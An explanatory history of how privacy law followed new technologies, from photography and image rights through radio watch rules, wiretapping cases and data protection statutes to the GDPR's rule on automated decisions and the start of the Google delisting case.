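The French date is approximate in one sense, because French judgments do not formally bind later courts as common-law precedents do. In the French case, Alexandre Dumas, the author of *The Three Musketeers*, sued a photographer who had sold copies of photographs of him posing with his mistress. Meg Leta Jones's *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017) notes that Dumas admitted he had sold the photographer his rights in the pictures. The Paris court still ruled for Dumas, because it held that people must be able to withdraw their consent to exposure in order to protect their dignity.

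In this respect the French judges went further than Warren and Brandeis, who thought that consent ended the right. The following year, a French press law set a fine of 500 francs for publishing facts about a person's private life in a periodical, if that person complained. Warren and Brandeis cited the law as proof that a right to privacy already existed in France. French judges developed a broader right in the 1950s and 1960s, and the legislature added it to the civil code in 1970.

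In July 1898, two photographers broke into the house where the former German chancellor Otto von Bismarck lay dead, photographed his body by flash and tried to sell the picture. Bismarck's children sued and won in Germany's highest court. *Recognising Information Privacy* (Schneider, 2020) dates the ruling to 28 December 1899. The judges relied on the break-in because German law recognised no general right over one's own likeness, so their reasoning would have failed if the photographers had taken the picture from the street. The scandal led the legislature to include such a right in a 1907 statute on artistic copyright. The statute required a person's consent to distribute or publicly display their picture, with exceptions for matters such as contemporary history and public gatherings. It covered ordinary photographs of living people as well as deathbed pictures.

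English judges had applied the law of confidence and contract against a photographer as early as 1888, and they relied on the same law for another century. In 1990 two men from a tabloid newspaper walked into the hospital room of the actor Gorden Kaye, who had serious head injuries, interviewed him and photographed him with a flash. The Court of Appeal said that English law gave him no right to privacy and that Parliament would have to create one. The court could only stop the paper from claiming that he had agreed to the interview.

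Parliament acted indirectly, through the Human Rights Act 1998, which brought the European Convention on Human Rights and its protection of private life into domestic law. The House of Lords relied on that protection in *Campbell v MGN* (2004), after the *Daily Mirror* photographed the model Naomi Campbell leaving a Narcotics Anonymous meeting and published details of her treatment. The judges ruled for her by three votes to two. They still treated the case as a breach of confidence, though the newspaper had never had a confidential relationship with her, and one judge suggested "misuse of private information" as a better name for the wrong. Lady Hale said that a picture of Campbell going out to buy milk would not have given her a claim. English law therefore protects private information but has no image right, which Schneider counts as a significant difference from Germany.

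Schneider also doubts the usual explanation for Germany's stronger privacy law, which is its experience of dictatorship. For photographs, at least, the dates support her, since the image right was 26 years old when the Nazis took power. A better explanation for the gap between Germany and England may be that German legislators were willing to act, and changed the statute within nine years of the Bismarck break-in. English judges waited for Parliament, which did not give them what they needed until 1998.

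### Was it the camera?

Jones objects to the chronology of the familiar account, in which the Kodak arrived and lawyers responded to it. Warren and Brandeis published ten years before the Brownie, when owning a Kodak was still an expensive hobby. Sales and production figures support her. Eastman sold about 5,000 of the 1888 model, according to *The Brownie Camera*, and had made only a little over 19,000 of a later model when production ended in 1897, according to *No. 2 Kodak, 1890*, from the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford.

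Jones puts more weight on the press and on how people saw themselves. She draws on the historian Samantha Barbas, who argues that middle-class Americans in growing cities increasingly judged one another by appearances and first impressions, and so became more sensitive about their own image. *Roberson* fits this account well. The portrait was flattering, and Parker remarked that other women would have taken it as a compliment. Roberson seems to have minded losing control of how strangers saw her, a harm that would have made little sense as a legal injury a century earlier. But a change in self-image is hard to date or measure, and photography could have partly caused it.

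Warren's motives also seem to have concerned newspapers more than cameras. Prosser popularised a story that Warren was angry about press coverage of his daughter's wedding, but *About Ned* points out that she was six years old in 1890. The legal scholar Amy Gajda suggests that he resented reports about his wife's prominent political family. *About Ned* suggests that he may have wanted to protect his brother Edward, a gay man who was living increasingly openly while newspapers covered homosexual scandals in detail. The evidence for this is circumstantial, since nobody has shown that Warren had his brother in mind when he wrote.

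The claim is also older than the Kodak. Godkin wrote about a right of privacy in 1880, and Warren and Brandeis cited an 1869 law journal on the unauthorised circulation of portraits. Together with the Dumas case, this makes it very hard to argue that the snapshot camera was necessary for a right over photographs.

Jones's point about price is less persuasive, because the camera's effect on the law did not depend on millions of people owning one. A single photographer with a fast shutter or a flash could take a picture without a sitting, and a newspaper or printer could then make thousands of copies. This was enough to defeat the contract argument that had worked in *Pollard*. Jones also reports that many cheap small cameras besides Eastman's were on the market, and that amateurs' pictures were turning up in advertisements and in stacks at dime stores well before 1900.

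The defendants in the leading American cases all wanted a picture to help sell something, and none was an amateur with a Kodak, the camera in the familiar story. Manola sued a theatre manager, Roberson sued a flour mill and a box manufacturer, and Pavesich sued an insurance company. New York's legislators responded to this commercial use in 1903 by regulating advertisers, while leaving people free to take photographs.

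## How did wireless and the telephone create duties to listen and to keep calls private?

New York's legislators restrained advertisers about a year after *Roberson*. Congress acted even faster after the *Titanic* sank, taking 99 days to order ships to keep a constant radio watch. But the U.S. Supreme Court did not hold that police generally need a judge's permission to listen in on telephone calls until 1967, almost ninety years after the first commercial telephone exchange opened.

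### One operator per ship

In thick fog on 23 January 1909, the Italian steamer *Florida* rammed the liner *Republic* off Nantucket. The *Florida*'s bow stopped a few feet from where the *Republic*'s only radio operator was sleeping, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). He called for help on battery power. Other ships took off about 1,650 people from the two vessels, and six were reported lost. President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for a radio law 16 days after the collision.

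Radio companies supported a bill that would make shipowners rent equipment from them, but some of them opposed rules on how they used the airwaves. One company told the U.S. Congress, "All that we ask is to be let alone". Shipowners worried that the radio companies would combine and raise rents. *An Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication* (1910) made ships carry radio and made the suppliers exchange messages with rival systems. A captain who left an American port without a working radio and a skilled operator risked a fine of up to $5,000.

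The government had three inspectors to cover every coast. According to Chamberlain's report for 1911, they made 524 inspections in the first three months, and customs officers reported three violations. The *Lexington* had sailed from Savannah while its operator was on a trolley ride. The *Templemore*, a cargo ship without radio, had signed on four well-known Baltimore residents as crew at a shilling a month, apparently to avoid counting them as passengers.

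Chamberlain advised Congress to get the existing law working before extending it to more kinds of ship. But the stranding of the steamer *Prinz Joachim* in November 1911 built support for the two-operator bill that reached the Senate in December. The gap in the law was therefore well known four months before the *Titanic* sailed.

### The *Californian*

On 14 April 1912, Cyril Evans, the *Californian*'s wireless operator, started work at seven in the morning and worked, with breaks for meals, until he went to bed that night. At about eleven, before he went to bed, he told the *Titanic* that his ship was stopped and surrounded by ice. The *Titanic*'s operator was exchanging passengers' messages with a shore station and told him to keep out. Evans told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that an officer came in for a chat at about a quarter past twelve. The officer said he picked up the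 headphones, but the device that made signals audible had stopped and needed winding.

Besides the missing radio watch, the crew failed to wake Evans when distress rockets appeared. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Circumstances in Connection with the SS Californian*, found that the ship's officers saw about eight white distress rockets and reported rockets to the captain. Nobody woke Evans until about 5:40 a.m. The inquiry concluded that the *Californian* could have reached the *Titanic* and might have saved many or all of those who died. Later investigators doubted that it could have arrived in time, but Evans could have started listening within moments if anyone had asked him.

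The inquiry's *Recommendations* pointed out that a British statute of 1911 already made it a crime for a captain not to go to a ship in distress when possible. That duty passes all three parts of the ownership test: the captain owed it, another ship's distress triggered it, and the state could prosecute. Listening for distress calls failed all three, so a captain could miss a call without breaking any rule, which made the duty to rescue much less effective.

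### What the new rules required

The British inquiry recommended continuous radio service "by night and day". The United States Senate Inquiry's *Recommendations* also called for an operator on duty at all times, a direct link to the bridge and a backup power supply. By 3 June both houses of Congress had passed almost identical radio bills, according to the newspaper article *Ocean Safety Act Appears in Senate* (1912).

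The July Act required two operators, but cargo ships could replace the second with a crew member who could recognise distress calls. Chamberlain explained that the link to the bridge was partly a means of enforcement, since it let the captain check that somebody was awake. After a dispute over backup power, Congress chose four hours at a range of 100 miles over six hours at 80, reasoning that the first call had to travel as far as possible. The $100 penalty for neglecting the watch was far below the maximum for sailing without radio.

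Three weeks later the U.S. Congress, in *An Act to regulate radio communication* (1912), required licences for private radio stations and their operators. Stations had to stop sending when they heard a distress call, unless they were helping. Anyone who knowingly sent a false distress call faced up to five years in prison. The August Act also required public shore stations to listen at regular intervals, though it did not itself require ships to keep a watch.

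Governments meeting in London that summer divided ships into three classes by their hours of radio service. The *Detailed Service Regulations appended to the International Radiotelegraph Convention*, published by His Majesty's Stationery Office (1913), left each government to choose a ship's class. A later conference on safety at sea produced a convention in January 1914 that based a ship's radio watch on the number of people on board, its speed and its route, according to a summary in The Spectator (1914).

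| Rules | Who had to listen | When | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, July 1912 | Operators under the captain's control | Always, while under way | $100 penalty on the captain |
| US Act, August 1912 | Public shore stations | At least two minutes in every fifteen, during working hours | Fines and loss of licence |
| London radio regulations, 1912 | Ships with continuous or limited hours of service | Always, or during working hours and ten minutes of every other hour | Loss of the operator's certificate or the ship's licence |
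| Safety convention, 1914 | Most passenger ships and some cargo ships | Always, or seven hours a day with a partial watch afterwards | Inspections and safety certificates |

The July Act made someone responsible for the watch, but it applied to ships leaving American ports, so it would not have covered the *Californian*, a British ship sailing from London to Boston. The 1914 convention would have required a constant watch on the same crossing if the ship had more than fifty people aboard.

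The Spectator considered ratification assured and expected the convention to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War intervened. Only five of the thirteen countries at the conference ratified it, according to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, and Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended. A new version followed in 1929. The reform's reputation for speed therefore rests mainly on the American statute, which itself came about twelve years after passenger liners began carrying commercial radio in 1900.

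### Keeping overheard messages secret

Anyone with a suitable receiver could overhear radio messages. Evans testified that the *Titanic* traffic he heard before going to bed was "all private messages". An operator listening for distress calls could hardly avoid hearing other people's messages, so a ban on listening would have defeated the purpose of the watch.

Congress dealt with this in the August Act by forbidding people who worked at a radio station, or knew of its operation, to reveal a message to anyone but the recipient or another station passing it on. Offenders faced a fine of up to $250, three months in prison, or both. An international convention of 1906 had already required governments to bind ships' operators to secrecy. The Act allowed disclosure when a court or "other competent authority" legally required it, which left open how far the government could go in listening to private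 messages.

### Olmstead's telephone

Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle police lieutenant, ran a large liquor-smuggling business during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped telephone lines in the streets near the smugglers' homes and in the basement of their office building, and listened for months. Their notes filled 775 typed pages. Wiretapping was a crime in Washington State, but the agents had not entered anyone's home or office to do it.

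The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal agents who had tapped telephone lines had neither searched nor seized anything. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the agents had taken no physical object and had only used their hearing. In his view, someone who installs a telephone intends to project their voice beyond the house. He added that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute.

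Justice Brandeis, who had written "The Right to Privacy" with Warren 38 years earlier, dissented. He argued that the Constitution had to cover methods of intrusion its drafters could not have known. The Court already protected sealed mail, and he saw no important difference between a letter and a call. Tapping was worse in one respect, because it exposed everyone who called the line or received a call from it, whatever they were discussing. Brandeis also objected that the government was relying on its own agents' crimes.

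### "Intercept and divulge"

Congress followed Taft's suggestion in 1934, perhaps without thinking much about wiretapping. Section 605 of the Communications Act extended the secrecy rules for radio to messages sent by wire. Under it, no person could "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents without the sender's authority. In 1937 the Supreme Court held in *Nardone v. United States* that "no person" included federal agents, and that testifying about a tapped call counted as divulging it. Two years later it also barred evidence that an illegal tap had led investigators to find.

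The Justice Department got around these rulings by reading the word "and" to mean that tapping was legal as long as nobody revealed the contents outside the government. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt secretly authorised taps on people suspected of subversion. A rule about disclosure made sense for radio operators, who had to listen, but it did little to protect telephone callers from agents who had no need to listen.

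The duty under section 605 also had a weak enforcer. The section barred everyone, including federal agents, from intercepting a call and revealing it. But the power to prosecute belonged to the Justice Department, whose own agents were doing much of the tapping. Defendants could have the evidence excluded from federal trials, but people whom the government tapped and never charged would usually not find out.

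### Katz and the 1968 statute

Charles Katz placed bets by telephone from a public booth in Los Angeles. FBI agents attached a microphone and recorder to the outside of the booth. Because they did not tap the wire or enter the booth, this was not a search under *Olmstead*. In December 1967 the Supreme Court ruled for Katz by seven votes to one, holding that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". The government pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so Katz could be seen from outside. Justice Stewart replied that Katz had shut the door to avoid being heard.

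The agents had good reason to suspect Katz and limited themselves to recording his side of the calls. Stewart thought a judge could properly have authorised this, but the search was unconstitutional because the agents had acted without a judge's approval. Justice Harlan proposed the test that later courts adopted: a person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

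Congress passed a federal wiretap statute six months later, as Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968. It made most private wiretapping a federal crime and set conditions for police:

- A judge had to find probable cause that the target was involved in one of a list of crimes.
- Investigators had to show that ordinary methods had failed, or were unlikely to work or too dangerous.
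- An order lasted at most 30 days, though a judge could extend it.
- People named in the order normally had to receive notice within 90 days of its end.

Victims of illegal taps could sue for at least $1,000. The notice rule mattered because people can't sue over a tap they don't know about. The statute still allowed a tap if one party to the call agreed, and it left the president's national security powers unsettled. Congress did not create a court to approve foreign-intelligence taps until 1978.

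### Malone's telephone

Britain took longer to protect the privacy of calls. James Malone, an antique dealer, was on trial for handling stolen goods when a police officer's notebook revealed that the police had listened to one of his calls. The Post Office, which ran the telephone network, had tapped his line at the request of the police, under a warrant from the Home Secretary. Malone sued the police in the High Court and lost in 1979. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, found that the tap was not a trespass, because the Post Office had used its own equipment, and that English law had no general right of privacy. The police could have calls tapped because nothing made it illegal. Megarry also said that the subject cried out for legislation.

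The government decided in 1980 not to legislate. Malone took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for him in August 1984. The judges accepted that states may sometimes need to tap telephones, but found English law too unclear about when officials could do so. Parliament passed the Interception of Communications Act in July 1985, 106 years after London's first telephone exchange opened.

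The Act made it a crime to intercept post or public telephone calls without authority. It was weaker than the American statute in important ways. Ministers, not judges, issued the warrants. The Act created a tribunal to hear complaints, but it generally barred lawyers from asking in court whether officials had tapped a call. Malone had learned of his tap from evidence at his trial, which a later defendant probably could not have done.

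### Why listening took months and privacy took decades

About 1,500 people died on the *Titanic* in one night, and newspapers printed their names. Most people harmed by wiretapping didn't know about it. Those who did find out were often criminal defendants, such as a liquor smuggler and an illegal gambler, whom few politicians wanted to champion. The earlier *Republic* collision suggests that the death toll mattered too. It killed six people, and Congress took 17 months to pass a law, which didn't require ships to keep someone listening while their only operator slept.

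Whom the duty would bind seems at least as important as visibility. Visibility cannot explain the whole difference, because *Olmstead* was national news in 1928. Legislators were much slower to restrict the police than to protect messages from private snoops. Many American states had made private wiretapping a crime before *Olmstead*, and Congress bound radio operators to secrecy in 1912 without waiting for a public scandal.

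Another possible reason for this, besides self-interest, is that wiretaps can help solve serious crimes, whereas nobody had a good argument for leaving a ship's radio unattended. The two explanations are hard to separate because officials who wanted to keep the power to wiretap also had real cases in which it was useful. But legislators could have required warrants without banning taps, as they eventually did.

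In both countries, a court ruling prompted the legislature to act within a year. By then, legislation would also help the police, because after *Katz* and *Malone* they needed clear legal authority to tap telephones.

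## How did computer databases lead to data protection rights?

The 1968 American wiretap statute protected telephone calls in progress, but not the files that tax offices, employers and lenders already held on people. Those files were less dangerous when they were kept on paper in separate buildings, because collecting one person's records from all of them could take weeks. Computers made this much easier during the 1960s.

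### The National Data Center

The alarm over computer databases began with a proposal from economists. According to *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013), a committee led by Richard Ruggles of Yale spent three years studying federal economic data. Twenty agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers often could not find out what data existed. In April 1965 the committee recommended a national data center that would preserve the data and run analyses for scholars.

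Edgar Dunn, a consultant the government hired to review the idea, supported it that December. He thought making the tapes compatible, so that researchers could connect records in different files, mattered more than gathering them in one place. A study of poverty, for example, might need to match welfare payments with earnings. But an investigator who wanted everything the government knew about one person could use the same system. The Ruggles committee had suggested releasing only totals or disguised records, which would protect people only as long as officials followed that restriction.

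Some accounts, such as The MIT Press Reader's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, credit President Lyndon Johnson with proposing the center, but Kraus traces the proposal to a 1959 discussion at the American Economic Association. Congress held four hearings on the proposal in 1966 and 1967. Time magazine reported that Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House subcommittee, saw the center as a "computerized fact vampire". The government never built it.

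The legislators also learned about databases already in use. According to Lauer's *Database Panic*, the hearings revealed that private credit bureaus had Americans under surveillance. In October 1970 Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which let people find out what a credit bureau had on file about them and dispute mistakes.

The legal scholar Alan Westin defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's ability to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Warren and Brandeis had mainly wanted to stop publication, but Westin's definition also covered an organisation that published nothing and used a file to refuse someone a loan.

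### Hesse and Sweden

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law on 7 October 1970, less than three weeks before the American credit law. In December 1969, Hesse had decided to set up a central government computing office and a network of regional centres for its municipalities. Its legislators worried about residents' files, and also that the government would soon know far more than the parliament that was supposed to control it.

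The law bound public authorities in Hesse, and Jones notes that it applied only to automated processing. Residents could demand the correction of false data. The law also created a data protection commissioner to investigate complaints and monitor whether computers were shifting power towards the government. The commissioner could report and recommend but could not give orders.

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in May 1973, after protests over its 1970 census. Swedes had long been free to inspect official records. This seemed harmless when the records were on paper, but with computerised records a company might ask for a whole register on tape. The Data Act required anyone, including companies and public authorities, to get permission from a new Data Inspection Board before putting personal records into machine-readable form. In Hohfeld's terms, Swedish organisations lost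 their liberty to computerise records about people, and the Board gained a power to restore it. The permit system proved laborious, and in 1982 Sweden limited the requirement largely to sensitive files.

### Fair information practices

In the United States, Elliot Richardson, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), appointed a committee on computerised records in 1972. Its members included data managers, state legislators and Arthur Miller, a law professor who had written a book attacking data banks. Many members, probably most, felt no urgency at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. The committee concluded that computers were making it easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems.

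The HEW committee's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, published in July 1973, proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice for all automated personal data systems, private as well as public, with criminal penalties and a right to sue. Most later data protection laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016, contain some version of the Code's five principles.

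| Principle of 1973 | What it became in law | US Privacy Act of 1974 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record system may be secret | Duty to disclose | Agencies publish a notice of each system | Organisations tell people what data they use and why |
| People can find out what is in their record and how the organisation uses it | Right of access | See and copy one's own record | Obtain a copy of one's data |
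| No new use without consent | Duty to keep to the original purpose | No disclosure without written consent, with exceptions | No use incompatible with the original purpose |
| People can correct their record | Right of correction | Request a change, and sue if the agency refuses | Have inaccurate data corrected |
| Data must be reliable and safe from misuse | Duties of accuracy and security | Accurate records and safeguards | Accurate data, and security suited to the risk |

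A right of access has no effect until somebody asks to see a file, and most people do not know which organisations hold data about them. Duties of purpose and security also protect people who never ask. But these duties need an enforcer who can look inside the organisation, and the American law did not create one.

The committee also opposed a universal identification number for Americans. It feared that organisations would use the Social Security number to assemble dossiers from scattered files. Dunn called this kind of linking "record association", but the committee was considering it from the point of view of the people in the records.

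Congress passed the Privacy Act at the end of 1974. The *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* counts the HEW committee's work among the more significant influences on it. The immediate trigger was the Watergate scandal, which forced President Nixon to resign that August. His aides had tried to use tax records against his opponents. The Act bound federal agencies and, according to the hobbyists' magazine Creative Computing (1976), protected information "whether in computers or on cards". But it covered only records that an agency retrieved by a person's name or number, and an agency could share them without consent for any "routine use" it had announced, if that use was compatible with the original purpose.

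### Why Congress stopped at federal records

The HEW committee had wanted one code for everybody, but according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, the bill only told a commission to study private companies' data banks and recommend any changes in the law. Watergate probably made this easier to accept, because it was a scandal about officials, and one of the bill's sponsors, Sam Ervin, had chaired the Senate's investigation of it. Congress had also dealt with the credit bureaus, the private databases that had caused the most concern, four years earlier.

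Jones's broader explanation is that American politicians tended to see computers as a cure for bias, corruption and waste. In his foreword to the HEW committee's work, for example, Richardson's successor, Caspar Weinberger, looks forward to computers reducing overpayments and errors in welfare. But enthusiasm for computers can't be the whole explanation, because Hesse's government also wanted efficient computing and regulated it while building it.

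Events after 1974 may matter as much. The study commission reported in 1977 that the Privacy Act had not brought the general benefits people expected, and then disbanded. Hesse and Sweden had permanent officials who could argue for stronger laws every year, while Americans had to wait for a scandal to prompt new ones. In 1988, Congress protected video rental records after a newspaper obtained a list of the films that Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Laws for particular sectors accumulated in this way, with large gaps between them. In 2018, California gave its residents general privacy rights against many businesses.

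### West Germany and France

West Germany's federal parliament took longer than Hesse to pass a data protection law because, as Jones explains, many people thought existing law was enough. A government plan to give every resident an identification number made it harder to believe this. The Federal Data Protection Act of January 1977 covered federal authorities and private companies, and barred them from processing personal data unless a law allowed it or the person consented. This reversed the usual rule that people may do whatever the law does not forbid.

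The French law followed a March 1974 story in *Le Monde* that revealed SAFARI, a project to connect the files of different government departments using each person's national identification number. The headline called it a hunt for the French. The prime minister stopped departments from connecting more files, and a commission began work on legislation, which parliament passed on 6 January 1978. The law applied to public bodies and companies, which had to notify a new data protection authority of their automated processing of personal data.

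Computers were not consumer products in these years, so the table counts from 1951, when the U.S. Census Bureau received its first UNIVAC, one of the earliest commercial computers.

| Law | Trigger | Whom it bound | Years from 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse, 1970 | New government computing centres | Public authorities in the state | 19 |
| Sweden, 1973 | Protests over the 1970 census | Public authorities and companies | 22 |
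| United States, 1974 | Watergate | Federal agencies | 23 |
| West Germany, 1977 | Plans for identification numbers | Federal authorities and companies | 26 |
| France, 1978 | SAFARI | Public bodies and companies | 27 |

Outside the United States, people objected mainly to what governments were about to do. Unlike the campaigners for a radio watch after the *Titanic*, they had no large group of victims to point to.

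Whom the laws bound seems to have depended more on how legislators framed the problem than on what triggered the legislation. Scandals about government files led to laws in both France and the United States, but only the French law covered companies. The French and the Swedes regulated computer files, which companies also kept, while Congress regulated the federal government's handling of records. Jones mentions Europe's experience of atrocities earlier in the century, which may well have influenced the Germans and the French, but Sweden had escaped Nazi occupation and still passed the first national law.

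### The census judgment

The West German government planned a census for spring 1983. Local authorities would be able to compare people's answers with their own population registers and correct the registers. Opponents organised a boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census in April and gave its judgment on 15 December.

The judges started from the constitution's protection of human dignity and the free development of personality. They reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will try not to attract attention. Someone who expects officials to record attendance at a political meeting may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as that person. The judges also thought that computers had left no personal data trivial, because the importance of any piece depends on what it can be combined with. They concluded that individuals must in principle be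 able to decide for themselves on the disclosure and use of their data, and called this the right of informational self-determination.

The state could override this right for an important public interest, if a clear statute stated the purpose and went no further than necessary. On this basis the court allowed most of the questionnaire but struck down the comparison with local registers. If the state required people to answer for statistics, it could not also use their answers to check up on them. The government held the census in 1987 under a revised law.

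Jones traces the idea to a working group that advised the federal government in 1971, but the 1983 judgment changed its legal status. The Act of 1977 gave people claims that parliament could repeal by a simple majority. After 1983 they also had an immunity in Hohfeld's sense, because an ordinary statute could not take the right away. But the right applied directly only against the state, and people still depended on statutes for most of their rights against companies.

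### From a treaty to the GDPR

National laws created a problem for trade, since a company could avoid them by sending its files abroad. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed on non-binding guidelines containing eight privacy principles. Americans had considerable influence on these guidelines. In January 1981 the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty usually known as Convention 108, which obliged countries that joined to put similar principles for automated data into their own law. Individuals could not enforce the treaty against a company until their own country passed such a law. Britain did so in 1984, partly because British businesses feared that other countries would refuse to send them data.

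In 1989 the French authority would not let Fiat send employees' records from France to its head office in Italy, which had no data protection law, until the company signed a contract promising to protect the records. Disputes like this threatened the single market that the European Community was building. The Data Protection Directive of October 1995 required every member state to pass laws with common rights and duties, and barred them from blocking data transfers to one another on privacy grounds. Businesses that moved data across borders therefore also stood to gain. The Directive was broad enough for the EU's highest court to apply it to Google's search results in 2014.

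The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, contains a right to the protection of personal data as well as the older right to private life. It became legally binding in December 2009, which placed EU legislators under much the same limit that German ones had faced since 1983. In April 2014, the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Charter to annul an EU law that made telephone companies store records of everyone's calls.

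*Data Rights in Transition* (Bosua, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) contrasts early data rights, which were pragmatic rules about fair processing, with older human rights that had more symbolic power. The Charter brought the two closer in legal status, though a right to inspect a database probably still means less to most people than freedom of speech.

The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, when member states were still applying the Directive in different ways. Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 about American surveillance strengthened its supporters, and the European Parliament backed it by 621 votes to 10 in March 2014. The EU adopted the final text in April 2016, and it applied from May 2018. As a regulation, it binds organisations directly, without needing national laws to implement it.

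Most of the rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation were already decades old when it was adopted. It changed enforcement more, by letting regulators fine a company up to €20 million or four per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The regulation was still written with files and databases in mind, so its rights of access and correction are harder to apply to personal data inside a trained AI model.

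### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

A French law of 1978 gave people rights over automated decisions long before most of them had any use for such rights. Accounts of the law's scope disagree. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a rule about court decisions, while Jones describes a right covering decisions with legal effects in general. The original text barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile. It allowed public authorities and private organisations to use a profile, but not as the only basis for such a decision. People could also find out and contest the reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

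American lenders were already using statistical credit scores in the 1970s, so the technology addressed by the French rule existed. But few French people are likely to have encountered it, and the rule led to little litigation. Article 15 of the 1995 Directive extended a version of the rule across the EU, and this later became Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and affect that person legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Stricter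 conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. European regulators said in 2017 that human involvement had to be meaningful. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, although its text uses the word "right". On their reading, a company breaks the law by making such a decision, even if the person affected never objects.

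Forty-five years after the French law, a dispute over credit scores gave the EU's highest court its first chance to interpret the rule. A German woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave the lender her score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. But the lender could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score. If the court had agreed with SCHUFA, the duty to explain the score would have fallen only on the lender, even though SCHUFA had the explanation.

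In December 2023 the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling placed the duty on the company that produced the score, which was able to perform it. It also exposed a weakness in the rule, which was written so early that the French legislators had imagined one organisation would both run the computer and make the decision.

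In the second ruling, C-203/22, issued in February 2025, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the credit agency would not say how the check worked. The court did not consider a complicated formula a sufficient explanation, and suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

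Large penalties took longer still. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it treated drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could be permanently deactivated. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that the case began with complaints a human rights group submitted for 171 French drivers. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, told Xinhua that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are major. Gore-Langton's (2026) *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has appealed.

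### Reform in Britain and the EU

Britain kept the general prohibition after leaving the EU but had abandoned it by the time of the Uber fine. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and its rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now generally let a computer make significant decisions alone, as long as they tell the people affected and let them respond, reach a human and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

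If a British company suspended drivers today as Uber did, the lack of prior human review would probably no longer be unlawful in itself, but failing to inform the drivers still would be. The company still has a duty that the regulator can enforce, so the responsibility still has an owner. But drivers now have to ask for a human review after they have lost their accounts. Many will not ask, especially if they need the work and expect to lose.

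The European Commission proposed a looser rule for the EU in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban. Member states also resisted, and according to the campaign group EDRi, their first compromise draft left the change out.

A second draft followed in April 2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that this draft kept the prohibition with limited exemptions but loosened the exemption for contracts. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also have made it. This would help an online lender, for example, which might otherwise struggle to show that it needs a computer to make loan decisions, since bank clerks have long made them.

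According to the Council of the EU, the member states agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on 21 October 2026. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament had yet to agree on its own position. Until the member states and Parliament reach a deal, Article 22 applies as the EU adopted it in 2016.

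## How did search engines lead to a right to be delisted?

The 1995 Data Protection Directive let people have data erased if an organisation was processing it unlawfully. It also let them object to otherwise lawful processing if they had compelling reasons. Its drafters were mostly thinking of organisations that kept files on people. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice applied both rules to Google, which started almost three years after the Directive and mainly indexed pages that other people had published.

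### Two notices in a newspaper

On 19 January and 9 March 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed notices of a property auction to recover unpaid social security debts. The notices named Mario Costeja González as an owner, and the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered them to attract bidders. A year later, anyone who wanted to find them on paper would have needed to know roughly which issue to read. But the publisher later put the edition online and Google indexed it, so a search for Costeja's name brought up both pages.

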